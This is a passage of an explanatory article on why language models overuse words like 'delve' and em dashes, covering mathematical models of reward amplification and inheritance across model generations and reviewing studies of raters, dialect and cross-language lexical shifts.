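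Full inheritance is unlikely, because developers also train on text by people. Suppose instead that a share $m$ of the next reference model's habit comes from its predecessor and the rest from the original 0.1%. With $R = e^{\Delta/\beta}$, each generation has two steps:

$$q_t = m\,x_t + (1-m)\,x_0, \qquad x_{t+1} = \frac{R\,q_t}{1+(R-1)\,q_t}$$

The first step gives the rate in the new reference model, and the second gives the rate after the reward has acted. While the phrase is rare, the inherited part grows by a factor of about $mR$ per generation. The phrase therefore takes off only if, roughly,

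$$m\,e^{\Delta/\beta} > 1$$

| Generation | Full inheritance ($m=1$) | Half ($m=0.5$) | One fifth ($m=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 98% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Long run | 100% | about 50% | about 0.6% |

The reward is the same in all three columns, but the phrase ends up in every answer in one, half the answers in another and about one in 170 in the third. A developer who started reusing more model-written text could therefore cause a tic without changing the reward. Conversely, filtering out only some of the inherited uses might be enough to make the phrase rare, since lowering $m$ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces its long-run rate from 50% to about 2%.

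A phrase can persist across generations without being inherited. With $m = 0$, every generation would still use the phrase in 0.3% of answers, because each would be trained on the same original text with the same reward. A rate that grows from one generation to the next is better evidence of inheritance, provided the reward and the original text have stayed the same.

Experiments with image generators show a similar dependence on outside data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained a generator for 20 rounds on pictures that a simulated user had picked from ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. When the training data consisted only of picked pictures and the user initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When the user initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead.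 When original pictures made up 90% of the training data in every round, the classes stayed close to even whichever one the user preferred.

The last result follows partly from simple arithmetic, because the picked pictures could never make up more than a tenth of the training data. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough original data leads to a single outcome from any starting point. Their guarantee is very conservative, though. At the experiment's settings, it applies only if no more than about one picture in ten billion is a picked one. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a threshold, but the proof gives only a rough idea of where it lies.

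Their simulated user's taste also drifted towards whatever the generator produced. In the illustration above, $\Delta$ is fixed. If raters come to like a phrase because they keep seeing it, $\Delta$ will grow as the tic spreads, and if they tire of it, $\Delta$ will shrink.

### Sampling as copying

Bentley and colleagues, whose 2026 paper supplied the general formula for popularity, compare that formula with the way a language model picks a token. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the chance of picking it is

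$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The formula resembles the one for people, in which an attractive variant gains by a factor of $e^{\beta U_i}$, but it has no term for the variant's current popularity, $p_i^{\,J}$. The score depends on the preceding text and on what the model learned in training, not on how many speakers are using the word now. At very high temperatures every token becomes equally likely. This corresponds to choosing at random with $J = 0$, whereas neutral copiers, with $J = 1$, choose common variants more often.

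Popularity matters again once a new model learns from the old one's text. At $T = 1$, a token's probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$, so sampling at temperature $T$ picks it with probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. If each new model learns the resulting frequencies exactly, the chain of models behaves like copying with $J = 1/T$, and any temperature below 1 produces conformity.

For example, a context might have two possible wordings and a temperature of 0.8. A wording with a probability of 1% then falls to 0.32% in one generation, while one at 60% rises to 62%. A reward would have to triple the odds of the rare wording to keep it at 1%. Reusing low-temperature text should therefore remove rare phrases and entrench any that are already the model's most likely choice.

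### Chains of learners

Cognitive scientists have studied chains like this as iterated learning, in which each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers the language behind them and produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes learners who combine the examples with a prior, which represents how readily they would adopt each language before seeing any evidence. If each learner picks a language at random according to its resulting probability, the chain converges to the prior. The starting language has little effect after the first few learners, while the prior influences all of them.

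In their model with two languages, A and B, suppose learners give A a prior probability of 60%, and each sees a single example, which points to the wrong language 5% of the time. A learner whose predecessor spoke A then adopts A with a probability of about 92%, and one whose predecessor spoke B adopts B with a probability of about 88%. Most learners therefore keep their predecessor's language, but a switch from B to A is slightly more likely than a switch from A to B. Whichever language the chain starts with, the chance that a learner speaks A approaches 60%, and the gap shrinks by about a fifth per generation.

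For a language model, the prior is roughly what the base model would write before it is trained on its predecessor's answers. On this account, a tic that came from a reward should fade along a chain of models that each only imitate the one before, as long as they all start from the same base model. But if newer base models learn from web pages full of the tic, the prior changes.

The result depends on how the learners choose. Learners who always adopt the most probable language would ignore the 60% prior in this example and follow the evidence, so the two languages would be equally common in the long run. If the prior for A were above 95%, they would all speak A. Neural networks also don't learn exactly as the theory assumes, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes them as still far from ideal Bayesian learners. It is therefore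 largely up to experiments to show whether a chain of models returns to its prior, exaggerates it or ignores it.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, assumed that learners settle on the most probable hypothesis and argued that a slight bias in the prior would eventually take over completely. They tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral, using a puzzle about which of several objects switch on a light. Each model guessed a rule from a few examples, then made up examples for the next model in the chain. With five objects there were 243 possible rules. As the chain went on, the models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero.

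The researchers also introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding to the instructions an irrelevant sentence about turning off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence for a different rule, chains at five of the six bias strengths they tested became almost certain that the screen did not switch on the light.

Adding a filter made the rules more accurate but did not remove the bias, because rules with and without it could both fit the examples. In one version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples without a filter, and 7.7 when a program checked each rule against them. The share of final rules with the planted bias rose from 70% to 80%. Similarly, a filter that checks only whether answers are correct would not remove a verbal tic that leaves them correct.

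In another test, the models invented acronyms in batches of 20, using their own previous batch as examples. When four of the first 20 acronyms spelled common words, about 94% of the final batch did. Using only the acronyms that were not common words as examples for the next batch reduced this to 25%.

The closest of these experiments to ordinary training used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In each round, Ren and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write answers, had another model rank them for helpfulness, and trained Llama 2 on the rankings. Its answers grew longer over the rounds and ended up much longer than those of a model trained with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while keeping the answers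 helpful, but a stronger instruction made them less helpful. Because the ranking model was selecting answers throughout, this experiment shows selection at least as much as drift towards a prior.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts between models without any training. They started with 20 human-written texts and passed each through chains of 50 steps. Every step in a chain used the same model and the same instruction, which was either to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models, ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, and measured length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity.

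To find where a property was heading, they fitted a line that predicted its final value from its initial one. If the line has intercept $I$ and slope $b$, repeating the process leads to the value

$$\frac{I}{1-b}$$

They call this an attractor, and its strength is $1-b$. For example, if 50 steps turned a text of $L$ characters into one of $800 + 0.2L$, the attractor would be 1,000 characters and its strength 0.8. Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor, but that alone is weak evidence, because the slope falls below 1 whenever a chain gradually loses information about the original text. The differences between chains are more informative. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it, and it was stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties. Texts got shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o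 mini.

The attractors also depended on post-training. Assistant versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 moved towards shorter and more difficult texts than their base models did. Tics would presumably show up more in open-ended writing than in close paraphrase, but Perez and colleagues did not count particular words. Their chains also do not show inheritance, because the models never changed.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations. Each generation was trained on 50,000 passages from the previous one, always starting again from the same base model. Without any filter, rare sentence patterns disappeared first. A measure of diversity fell to 32% of its original level among the rarest quarter of patterns, but only to 88% among the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions were among the early losses, and irregular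 verb forms became 42.7% less common in English. Forms like "wrung" gave way to regular ones by the third generation, while "went" largely survived.

A tic such as "delve" starts out rare, so copying of this kind should normally eliminate it. Selection is therefore the more likely explanation when a rare word becomes more common, unless the new model's pretraining text already contains more of it. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the models' prior from the effect of how the passages were sampled. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which would make rare forms rarer even if the models learned perfectly. Keeping the best 70% of the passages, as judged by another model, largely preserved how systematically the models expressed meaning in sentence structure, whereas keeping a random 70% made almost no difference.

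### Turnover among common words

When people use language models to write, their texts mix human and model choices. Bentley and colleagues looked for signs of this in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. They built an index from the frequency of dashes and the words "significant", "crucial" and "showcase", and found that it rose sharply from early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

They also measured turnover, as earlier researchers had done with albums and dog breeds. For each year from 2010 to 2024, they removed grammatical words and stock terms such as "method" and "data", then ranked the rest by frequency. They made lists of the top 4 to 80 words and counted how many words on each list had not been on the previous year's. Average turnover rose sharply after 2023.

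How turnover changes with the length of the list may indicate how people choose. The simple rule for neutral copying makes turnover proportional to the length of the list, $y$. A later version, which Bentley and colleagues use, makes it proportional to $y^{0.86}$ and lets it rise slightly with population size. An exponent above 0.86 suggests conformity, and a lower one a taste for novelty. In the abstracts the exponent was 1.15 up to 2022 and 0.969 in 2023 and 2024. Doubling the list multiplied turnover by 2.2 in the first period and 1.96 in the second, compared with 1.8 under neutral copying. Both exponents suggest modest conformity, with the later one closer to neutral.

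The vocabulary of the abstracts grew faster after 2023 than the earlier trend predicted. Language models could still be making writing more uniform, because a few words can become more common across many papers while the total number of different words also increases. In a separate collection where GPT-3.5 and people answered the same questions, GPT-3.5 added new words slightly more slowly than people as the amount of text grew.

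Bentley and colleagues caution that aggregate data cannot reveal the mechanisms behind individual choices. The same turnover could arise because researchers paste in model-written sentences, because they imitate a style they have read, or because new subjects bring new words. The last possibility is serious because research on language models was growing quickly. The later exponent also comes from only two year-to-year comparisons. Although the study is good evidence that the vocabulary of abstracts changed, it is weak evidence about who was copying whom.

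### Where the comparison breaks down

Most theories of fashion describe large populations, in which one person's choice hardly matters, but only a few developers train the leading language models. Chance in the sampling of examples still has little effect. With 50,000 examples, a phrase that appears in 1% of them would typically drift by about 0.04 percentage points. Chance has a larger effect through the developers' decisions, because one company's choice of raters, example answers or reward signal affects its whole line of models, without thousands of other speakers to average it out.

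A developer can also change the process centrally, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the reward that favoured goblins. The closest human equivalent is a spelling reform. A developer can change $\Delta$, $\beta$ and $m$ in the formula between generations, so past generations are a poor guide to the next one.

A word's frequency in a product can jump overnight when the developer replaces the model behind it. This makes the S-shaped curve hard to test, because five generations give only five points, too few to tell a steady rise in log-odds from a couple of chance jumps. Public text may show a smoother curve, but that curve also reflects how quickly people adopt the new model.

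Finally, a single model writes to millions of people. When it starts using a phrase in 10% of its answers instead of 1%, its readers see the phrase more often without anyone having copied anyone else. The model has no information about how often it has used the phrase in other conversations, so it cannot respond to overuse by avoiding it. If reward and inheritance stay constant, the formulas produce a rise and then a plateau, but never a fall. Readers' boredom or ridicule can reduce a tic only by changing the training or the instructions, such as what raters prefer, which examples developers keep or what text the next base model learns from.

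## Do human raters teach models their favourite words?

One common explanation for verbal tics is that raters like certain words and training teaches models to use them. In the reinforcement learning formulas, the raters' preference would be part of $\Delta$, the extra score for answers that contain the word. Even a small $\Delta$ can make a rare word common. Researchers have tested this explanation mainly on "delve" and similar words in scientific writing. They have good evidence that models pick up such words in post-training, but much weaker evidence that raters prefer them.

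### Twenty-one overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, analysed 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 7,300 words that were significantly more common in 2024 than in 2020. Some increases had an obvious cause, as with "omicron", so the researchers worked down the list from the steepest increase and kept the first 50 words that no discovery or world event explained. One of them was "delves", which had become 68 times as common.

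A word can become more common in papers for reasons unrelated to language models. "Mash" became ten times as common over the same period, but ChatGPT is not known for using it. Juzek and Ward therefore had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. GPT-3.5 used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had. These "focal words" include forms of "delve", "underscore" and "showcase", as well as "intricate", "realm" and "groundbreaking". GPT-3.5 wrote "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 times in PubMed abstracts.

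### Other places the words could come from

Juzek and Ward considered several explanations besides raters. The words could be common in the pretraining text or in the SFT examples. The model's architecture could favour them, or so could an algorithm such as the one that splits text into tokens. The model might associate them with academic writing, or settings such as the temperature might matter. OpenAI has not published the details needed to check most of these directly, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence.

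To check the pretraining text, they counted the focal words in PubMed and arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news. "Delves" was most common on arXiv, at 3.2 per million words, so copying such text would not produce a rate of 183. The case against pretraining text as the source is weaker for some of the other words. "Surpasses" occurs 11.2 times per million words on arXiv and 4.0 times in GPT-3.5's abstracts, and "boasts" is more common in the news collection than in GPT-3.5's writing.

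To test the architecture, they used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share the same one, a base model and a chat model that Meta had also trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. They measured each text's entropy per word, which is lower when the text is easier for a model to predict.

| | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| GPT-3.5 abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

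Llama 2's base model predicted both kinds of abstract about equally well, while its chat model predicted GPT-3.5's more easily. Post-training had apparently moved the model towards ChatGPT's style, a shift that the architecture alone cannot explain. But the measurement covers the whole style of the abstracts, not just the focal words. SFT on examples written in a similar style could also have produced the result without any preference among raters. In Llama 3, the chat model's two scores were almost the same, at 1.174 and 1.165.

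### People who disliked "delve"

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text containing the focal words. They recruited 201 people in India through the website Prolific and showed them pairs of short abstracts describing the same paper. GPT-3.5 had written one abstract with at least three focal words and the other with none. After the researchers removed inattentive participants, 607 choices between such pairs remained. Participants chose the version without focal words slightly more often, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.174).

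While preparing the pairs, the researchers had noticed that GPT-3.5 often put "delve" in the first sentence, so they analysed those pairs separately. Participants rejected the "delve" version about 58% of the time, a statistically significant result (p = 0.023). In the other pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, which is too close to an even split to show a clear preference.

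This complicates the idea that raters taught models to use "delve", because raters who disliked the word would have trained the model to use it less. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate the word with AI. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged in April 2024, before the study, that its models overused certain words, whereas ChatGPT's first raters worked before its public release. If so, "delve" had become what Labov called a stereotype, and the study measured the stigma instead of the earlier preference. That is plausible, but there is still no direct evidence that earlier raters preferred the word.

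The design may also have made the focal-word versions worse, because GPT-3.5 had to include words like "surpasses" even when the paper had not surpassed anything. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this problem and recommend a larger study with more natural texts.

If raters come to dislike a tic, their choices should start to select against it. When the researchers repeated the writing task with the later GPT-4o mini, the rate of "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. The possible causes they list include changes in raters' preferences, deliberate intervention by OpenAI and side effects of their own method.

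### Imitating the work of raters

The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), used natural variation between texts instead of inserting words into them. Juzek and Ward first listed words that post-training might have encouraged by giving the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 and comparing the continuations. The instruct version has been through post-training, which for Llama 3 includes direct preference optimisation.

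The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, or about 29-fold. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, at 8,343%, but the base model's rate of 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses, so the exact percentage is unreliable. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and all but one of them significantly more than the human authors did. These words included 28 of 32 that earlier research had associated with AI. A few were included only because of the sample, such as "radar", which was the subject of several abstracts.

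For each of 50 papers, Llama 3.2 Instruct wrote 500 abstracts from the paper's keywords. The researchers removed abstracts that were too long or too short. They also removed any that contained one of the original 21 focal words, because they expected a backlash against "delve". They scored each of the remaining 8,710 abstracts by adding up the percentage increases of its words. They then made 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring abstract of similar length about the same paper.

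The researchers recruited 400 people from Global South countries where English is an official language or has many speakers, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Nearly half failed attention checks, read implausibly fast or completed too few pairs. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices and picked the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time.

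Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each person judged up to 20 pairs and all the choices concerned the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and pairs, but its reported p-value (below 0.001) comes from testing whether the share differs from zero. The relevant test is whether it differs from 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of 2.4 points over an even split would arise by chance about one time in eight, which makes the result suggestive at best.

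A preference of this size could still matter if it is real. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the odds of choosing one answer over another are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their scores. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{52.4}{47.6} \approx 0.10$$

In the formula for reinforcement learning, this would multiply the odds of a high-scoring abstract by about 2.6 if $\beta$ were 0.1, and by nearly 7 if it were 0.05. Those effects are large for a barely noticeable preference, but much smaller than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". The preference is also for a whole group of words, so the part due to any one word is probably smaller.

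"Nuanced" caused the same difficulty as "delve". Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The word adds so much to the score that these pairs had the largest score differences. If the score measured what raters like, participants should have preferred the high-scoring abstract most strongly in these pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to readers as "delve" had, but they did not plan this comparison in advance.

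### Six families of models

*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) replaced the hand-picked word lists with an automatic method and applied it to Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. The base and instruct versions in each family continued 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021. For each text, the method checks whether a word occurs in a window of 50 tokens, so longer answers don't inflate the counts and a text that repeats a word counts only once.

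Let $H$, $B$ and $I$ be the shares of human, base-model and instruct-model windows that contain a word. The "Triangulated Preference Shift" is

$$\min(I-H,\; I-B) - \max(0,\; B-H)$$

The first part is positive only if the instruct model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. The second part subtracts any overuse the base model already had. If people use a word in 10% of windows, the base model in 12% and the instruct model in 20%, the shift is 8 points minus 2, or 6 points.

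Averaged over the six families, the shift was 7.5 points for "furthermore", 6.5 for "additionally", 5.7 for "highlight" and 5.2 for "crucial". The instruct models overused "suggest" by 9.3 points, but the base models already overused it by 9.6, so post-training did not cause the overuse.

Juzek and colleagues attribute these shifts to preference training, but their data show only that the shifts arise somewhere between the base model and the instruct model, and that stage also includes SFT. Isolating the raters' effect would require a third version of each model, taken after SFT but before preference training. The measure also favours common words. The two largest shifts were for "to" and "these". A word can gain several percentage points only if it occurs in several per cent of windows, so a rare word like "delve" could become fifty times as common and barely change its score.

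Studies of other kinds of repetition provide some evidence on each of the two stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research by Liu in which SFT preserved the diversity of a model's answers and direct preference optimisation reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A tic can therefore come from the training examples without any rater preferring it.

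### Did "delve" come from African English?

The best-known version of the rater explanation concerns dialect. As Juzek and Ward summarise it, "delve" may be more common in the English of the people who provide feedback, such as Nigerian English. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that the word in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that Nigerians criticised his remarks. The same year, Alex Hern argued in a Guardian column that cheap outsourced labour in Africa was shaping the English of AI.

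The first gap is that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated the answers that trained ChatGPT. TIME reported in 2023 that the company had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but removing toxic material is a different job from choosing the better of two answers.

It is also uncertain whether Nigerians use "delve" more than other English speakers. Juzek and Ward looked for their focal words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and did not find them especially common in any one. But most of its national collections contain only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delve" might occur just a few times in each.

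In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found "delve" to be about four times as common in a Nigerian collection of texts as in an American one, but the counts were tiny. The word appeared in 5 of about 400,000 pairs of neighbouring words in the Nigerian collection and 22 of about 7 million in the American one. Since a word normally belongs to two pairs, the five Nigerian pairs may represent only about three uses.

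Chooi's main contribution is a natural experiment on raters. In March 2024 the data company Scale AI cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan from its platform, Remotasks. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Meta used Scale AI's workers, Nigerians could have helped to train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used these workers, partly because it later bought 49% of Scale AI, but has no records of who rated either model.

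Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer the same prompts, then used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare the word pairs in their answers with those in the Nigerian and American collections. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
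| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference grew by 0.0033 during Llama 2's post-training and shrank by 0.0016 during Llama 3.1's, as the hypothesis predicts. But Llama 2 moved away from both Nigerian and American English, and the difference grew because it moved more from American English. The shifts are small, and Chooi acknowledges that the two collections differ in subject and genre as well as dialect.

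Contractions fit the hypothesis somewhat better. Llama 2's chat version favoured "it is" and "is not", in keeping with the formal style that Nigerian schools teach, while Llama 3.1's favoured "it's". Chooi argues that if post-training simply made models more formal, both should have avoided contractions. But Meta could also have changed its example answers or its instructions on tone between the two models. Contractions also became more common in OpenAI's models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, so the change may be part of a wider move towards informal answers.

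"Delve" itself does not follow the predicted pattern, because Llama 3.1, the model trained after the cut-off, used it more than Llama 2 did. The count rose from 1 word pair in the base version of Llama 2 to 7 in the chat version, and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. Chooi concludes that these counts are too small to settle the question.

*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes another version of the hypothesis, in which models pick up Nigerian usage from web text during pretraining rather than from raters. If so, base models should already overuse "delve", but Chooi's barely used it.

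Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment does not support the dialect hypothesis either. Most of its participants were African, but it had no comparison group from elsewhere, and the researchers had removed every abstract containing "delve". They suggest other reasons why raters might favour such words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so the raters' choices could reflect ordinary language change between human generations. Raters may also be skimming unfamiliar text under time pressure and treating certain words as a sign of quality.

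### The same habits in 34 languages

If Nigerian or Kenyan English were the main source of models' favourite words, we would have little reason to expect the same favourites in Czech or Chinese. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language and gave the first half of each sentence to GPT-4.1 mini. He calculated the share of the model's continuations and the share of the real ones that contained each word within a 12-token window, then ranked words by the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. The list included only words that occurred in at least 20 of the model's continuations.

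In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian and Turkish. Nouns such as "importance" were on the lists in 20 languages and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. Juzek also compared the lists using numerical representations of meaning. The best matches for the top English words had an average similarity of 0.730, compared with 0.668 for randomly chosen words of the same grammatical types.

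The half-sentence task may exaggerate the overuse. A model with no information about what happened next can always add that somebody emphasized the importance of something. The model was also set to choose the most likely token every time, so it would consistently pick a word that was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Juzek found that higher temperatures barely changed the ranking of overused words, but they may still have changed how often each one appeared.

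He then checked whether real news writing had changed. In a collection of 7.1 billion tokens, he compared the 20 most overused words in each language with 20 words that the model and people had used about equally often.

| Change from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024 | Overused words | Comparison words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean across languages | +15.1% | −4.5% |
| Median across languages | +14.1% | −2.8% |
| Mean when all word types are included | +10.4% | +0.6% |
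| Mean for the top 50 words | +9.9% | −3.5% |

The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. In 28 languages, they rose more or fell less than the comparison words. The largest increases were in Romanian (88.9%), German (70.8%) and Czech (49.7%), and the increase in English was 25.5%. The largest falls were in Persian (33.2%), Japanese (29.9%) and Korean (22.2%). All 34 changes were statistically significant, but with this much text even trivial changes would be.

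Juzek had data back to 2012 for ten languages, and tracked words for emphasis, importance and care or rigour. Their use was fairly steady until 2022 and then rose considerably. He avoids strong claims about the cause because he could not control for yearly changes in the mix of news sites in the collection. The increases were much smaller than in scientific English, perhaps because journalists usually write in a language they know very well and need less help.

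These results count against dialect as a complete explanation, but not against the influence of raters. Juzek suggests that a preference learned mostly from English feedback could carry over to other languages, because a model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. The study cannot test this, since OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4.1 mini for comparison. The habits also differ between developers' models. On English text, the ranking of overused words correlated at 0.85 between GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 between GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini.

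### A preference for the familiar

Raters may also favour whatever sounds familiar, in any language. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily read text as more truthful. The researchers express the bias as part of the reward for an answer $a$:

$$r(a) = r_{\text{true}}(a) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(a) + \epsilon$$

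Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_0(a)$ is its probability under a base model and $\epsilon$ is noise. A base model learns to predict ordinary text, so a high probability is a reasonable stand-in for familiarity. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters prefer the more familiar of two equally useful answers.

To measure $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the answer more probable under the base model got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

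Reinforcement learning then strengthens the bias. Substituting this reward into the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(a)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, each probability is raised to the power $\gamma$ and rescaled so that they add up to 1. This is the formula for conformity among people, with $\gamma$ in place of $J$. If one wording has a probability of 40% and its only equally useful alternative has 60%, the first falls to 31% at $\gamma = 2$, as before, and to 12% at $\gamma = 5$. The measured $\alpha$ cannot be used directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

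The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective. Some of the apparent bias towards familiar text could therefore be a reasonable dislike of awkward text.

Typicality bias is a better explanation for similar answers than for "delve". It makes the most likely wording even more likely, which could account for thousands of answers that begin the same way. But it also makes rare wordings rarer, as sampling at a low temperature does. Base models seldom write "delve", so a general preference for familiar wording should normally remove it. The exception would be a context where "delve" was already the base model's most likely choice, such as the opening of a certain kind of essay. Otherwise the word needs some other advantage, such as sounding learned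 to a hurried rater.

### From rater to word

The explanation depends on a chain of steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Post-training makes models use certain words more | Shown in Llama 3.2 and in six families of open models |
| Preference training causes this, and not SFT | Inferred, because the comparisons of words cover both stages together |
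| Raters prefer texts with these words | Weak evidence for a group of words, with the opposite result for "delve" and "nuanced" |
| Raters prefer familiar text | Shown in one dataset, though partly mixed up with quality |
| Training turns a slight preference for a word into heavy use | Follows from the formulas, but nobody has measured it for these words |
| The preference comes from raters' local English | Not shown |

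Amplification has some experimental support in another area of style. *From lists to emojis* (2024), which Juzek and Ward cite, found that small differences in preference data can substantially change how much a model uses features such as bold text and emoji. None of the studies of "delve" trained a model on the choices it collected. Chooi proposes collecting choices from groups of raters who speak different varieties of English and training a model on each group's choices, starting each time from the same base model and SFT examples. If the resulting models differed in their use of "delve", the raters' English would be the likely cause. If they all used it equally often, and more than before preference training, the dialect explanation would fail, but raters' choices could still explain the increase.

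## Why did the em dash rise, and why has it receded in some newer models?

The em dash (—) is the long dash that sets off an aside or marks a sharp turn in a sentence. Its rise and fall is among the most clearly recorded of any language model tic, and writers have proposed at least half a dozen causes. Comparing models from different developers helps to test these explanations, because some models use the mark about ten times per 1,000 words and others never do, although their developers probably train on much the same kinds of text.

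### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5

Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, reports that GPT-3.5 did not overuse em dashes, that GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor, and that GPT-4.1 used even more. He gives no counts, but two other writers have measured OpenAI's models from GPT-4o onwards. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked each model for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, asked for LinkedIn, Reddit and blog posts and collected 15 answers per model. The script in Keleher's *Em dash investigation code* calculates dashes per character, so the table converts those results to a per-word rate, assuming six characters per word.

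| Model | Dashes per 1,000 words, Freeburg | Dashes per 1,000 words, Keleher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | about 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | about 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | about 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | not tested | about 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | about 4.3 |

The two sets of counts agree well on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The later figures are less exact. Keleher found only 19 dashes from GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 from GPT-5.5, so the difference between them could be chance. A second run by Freeburg put GPT-5.4 at 0.75 instead of 1.43. Still, all three newer models used the em dash much less than GPT-4.1 did.

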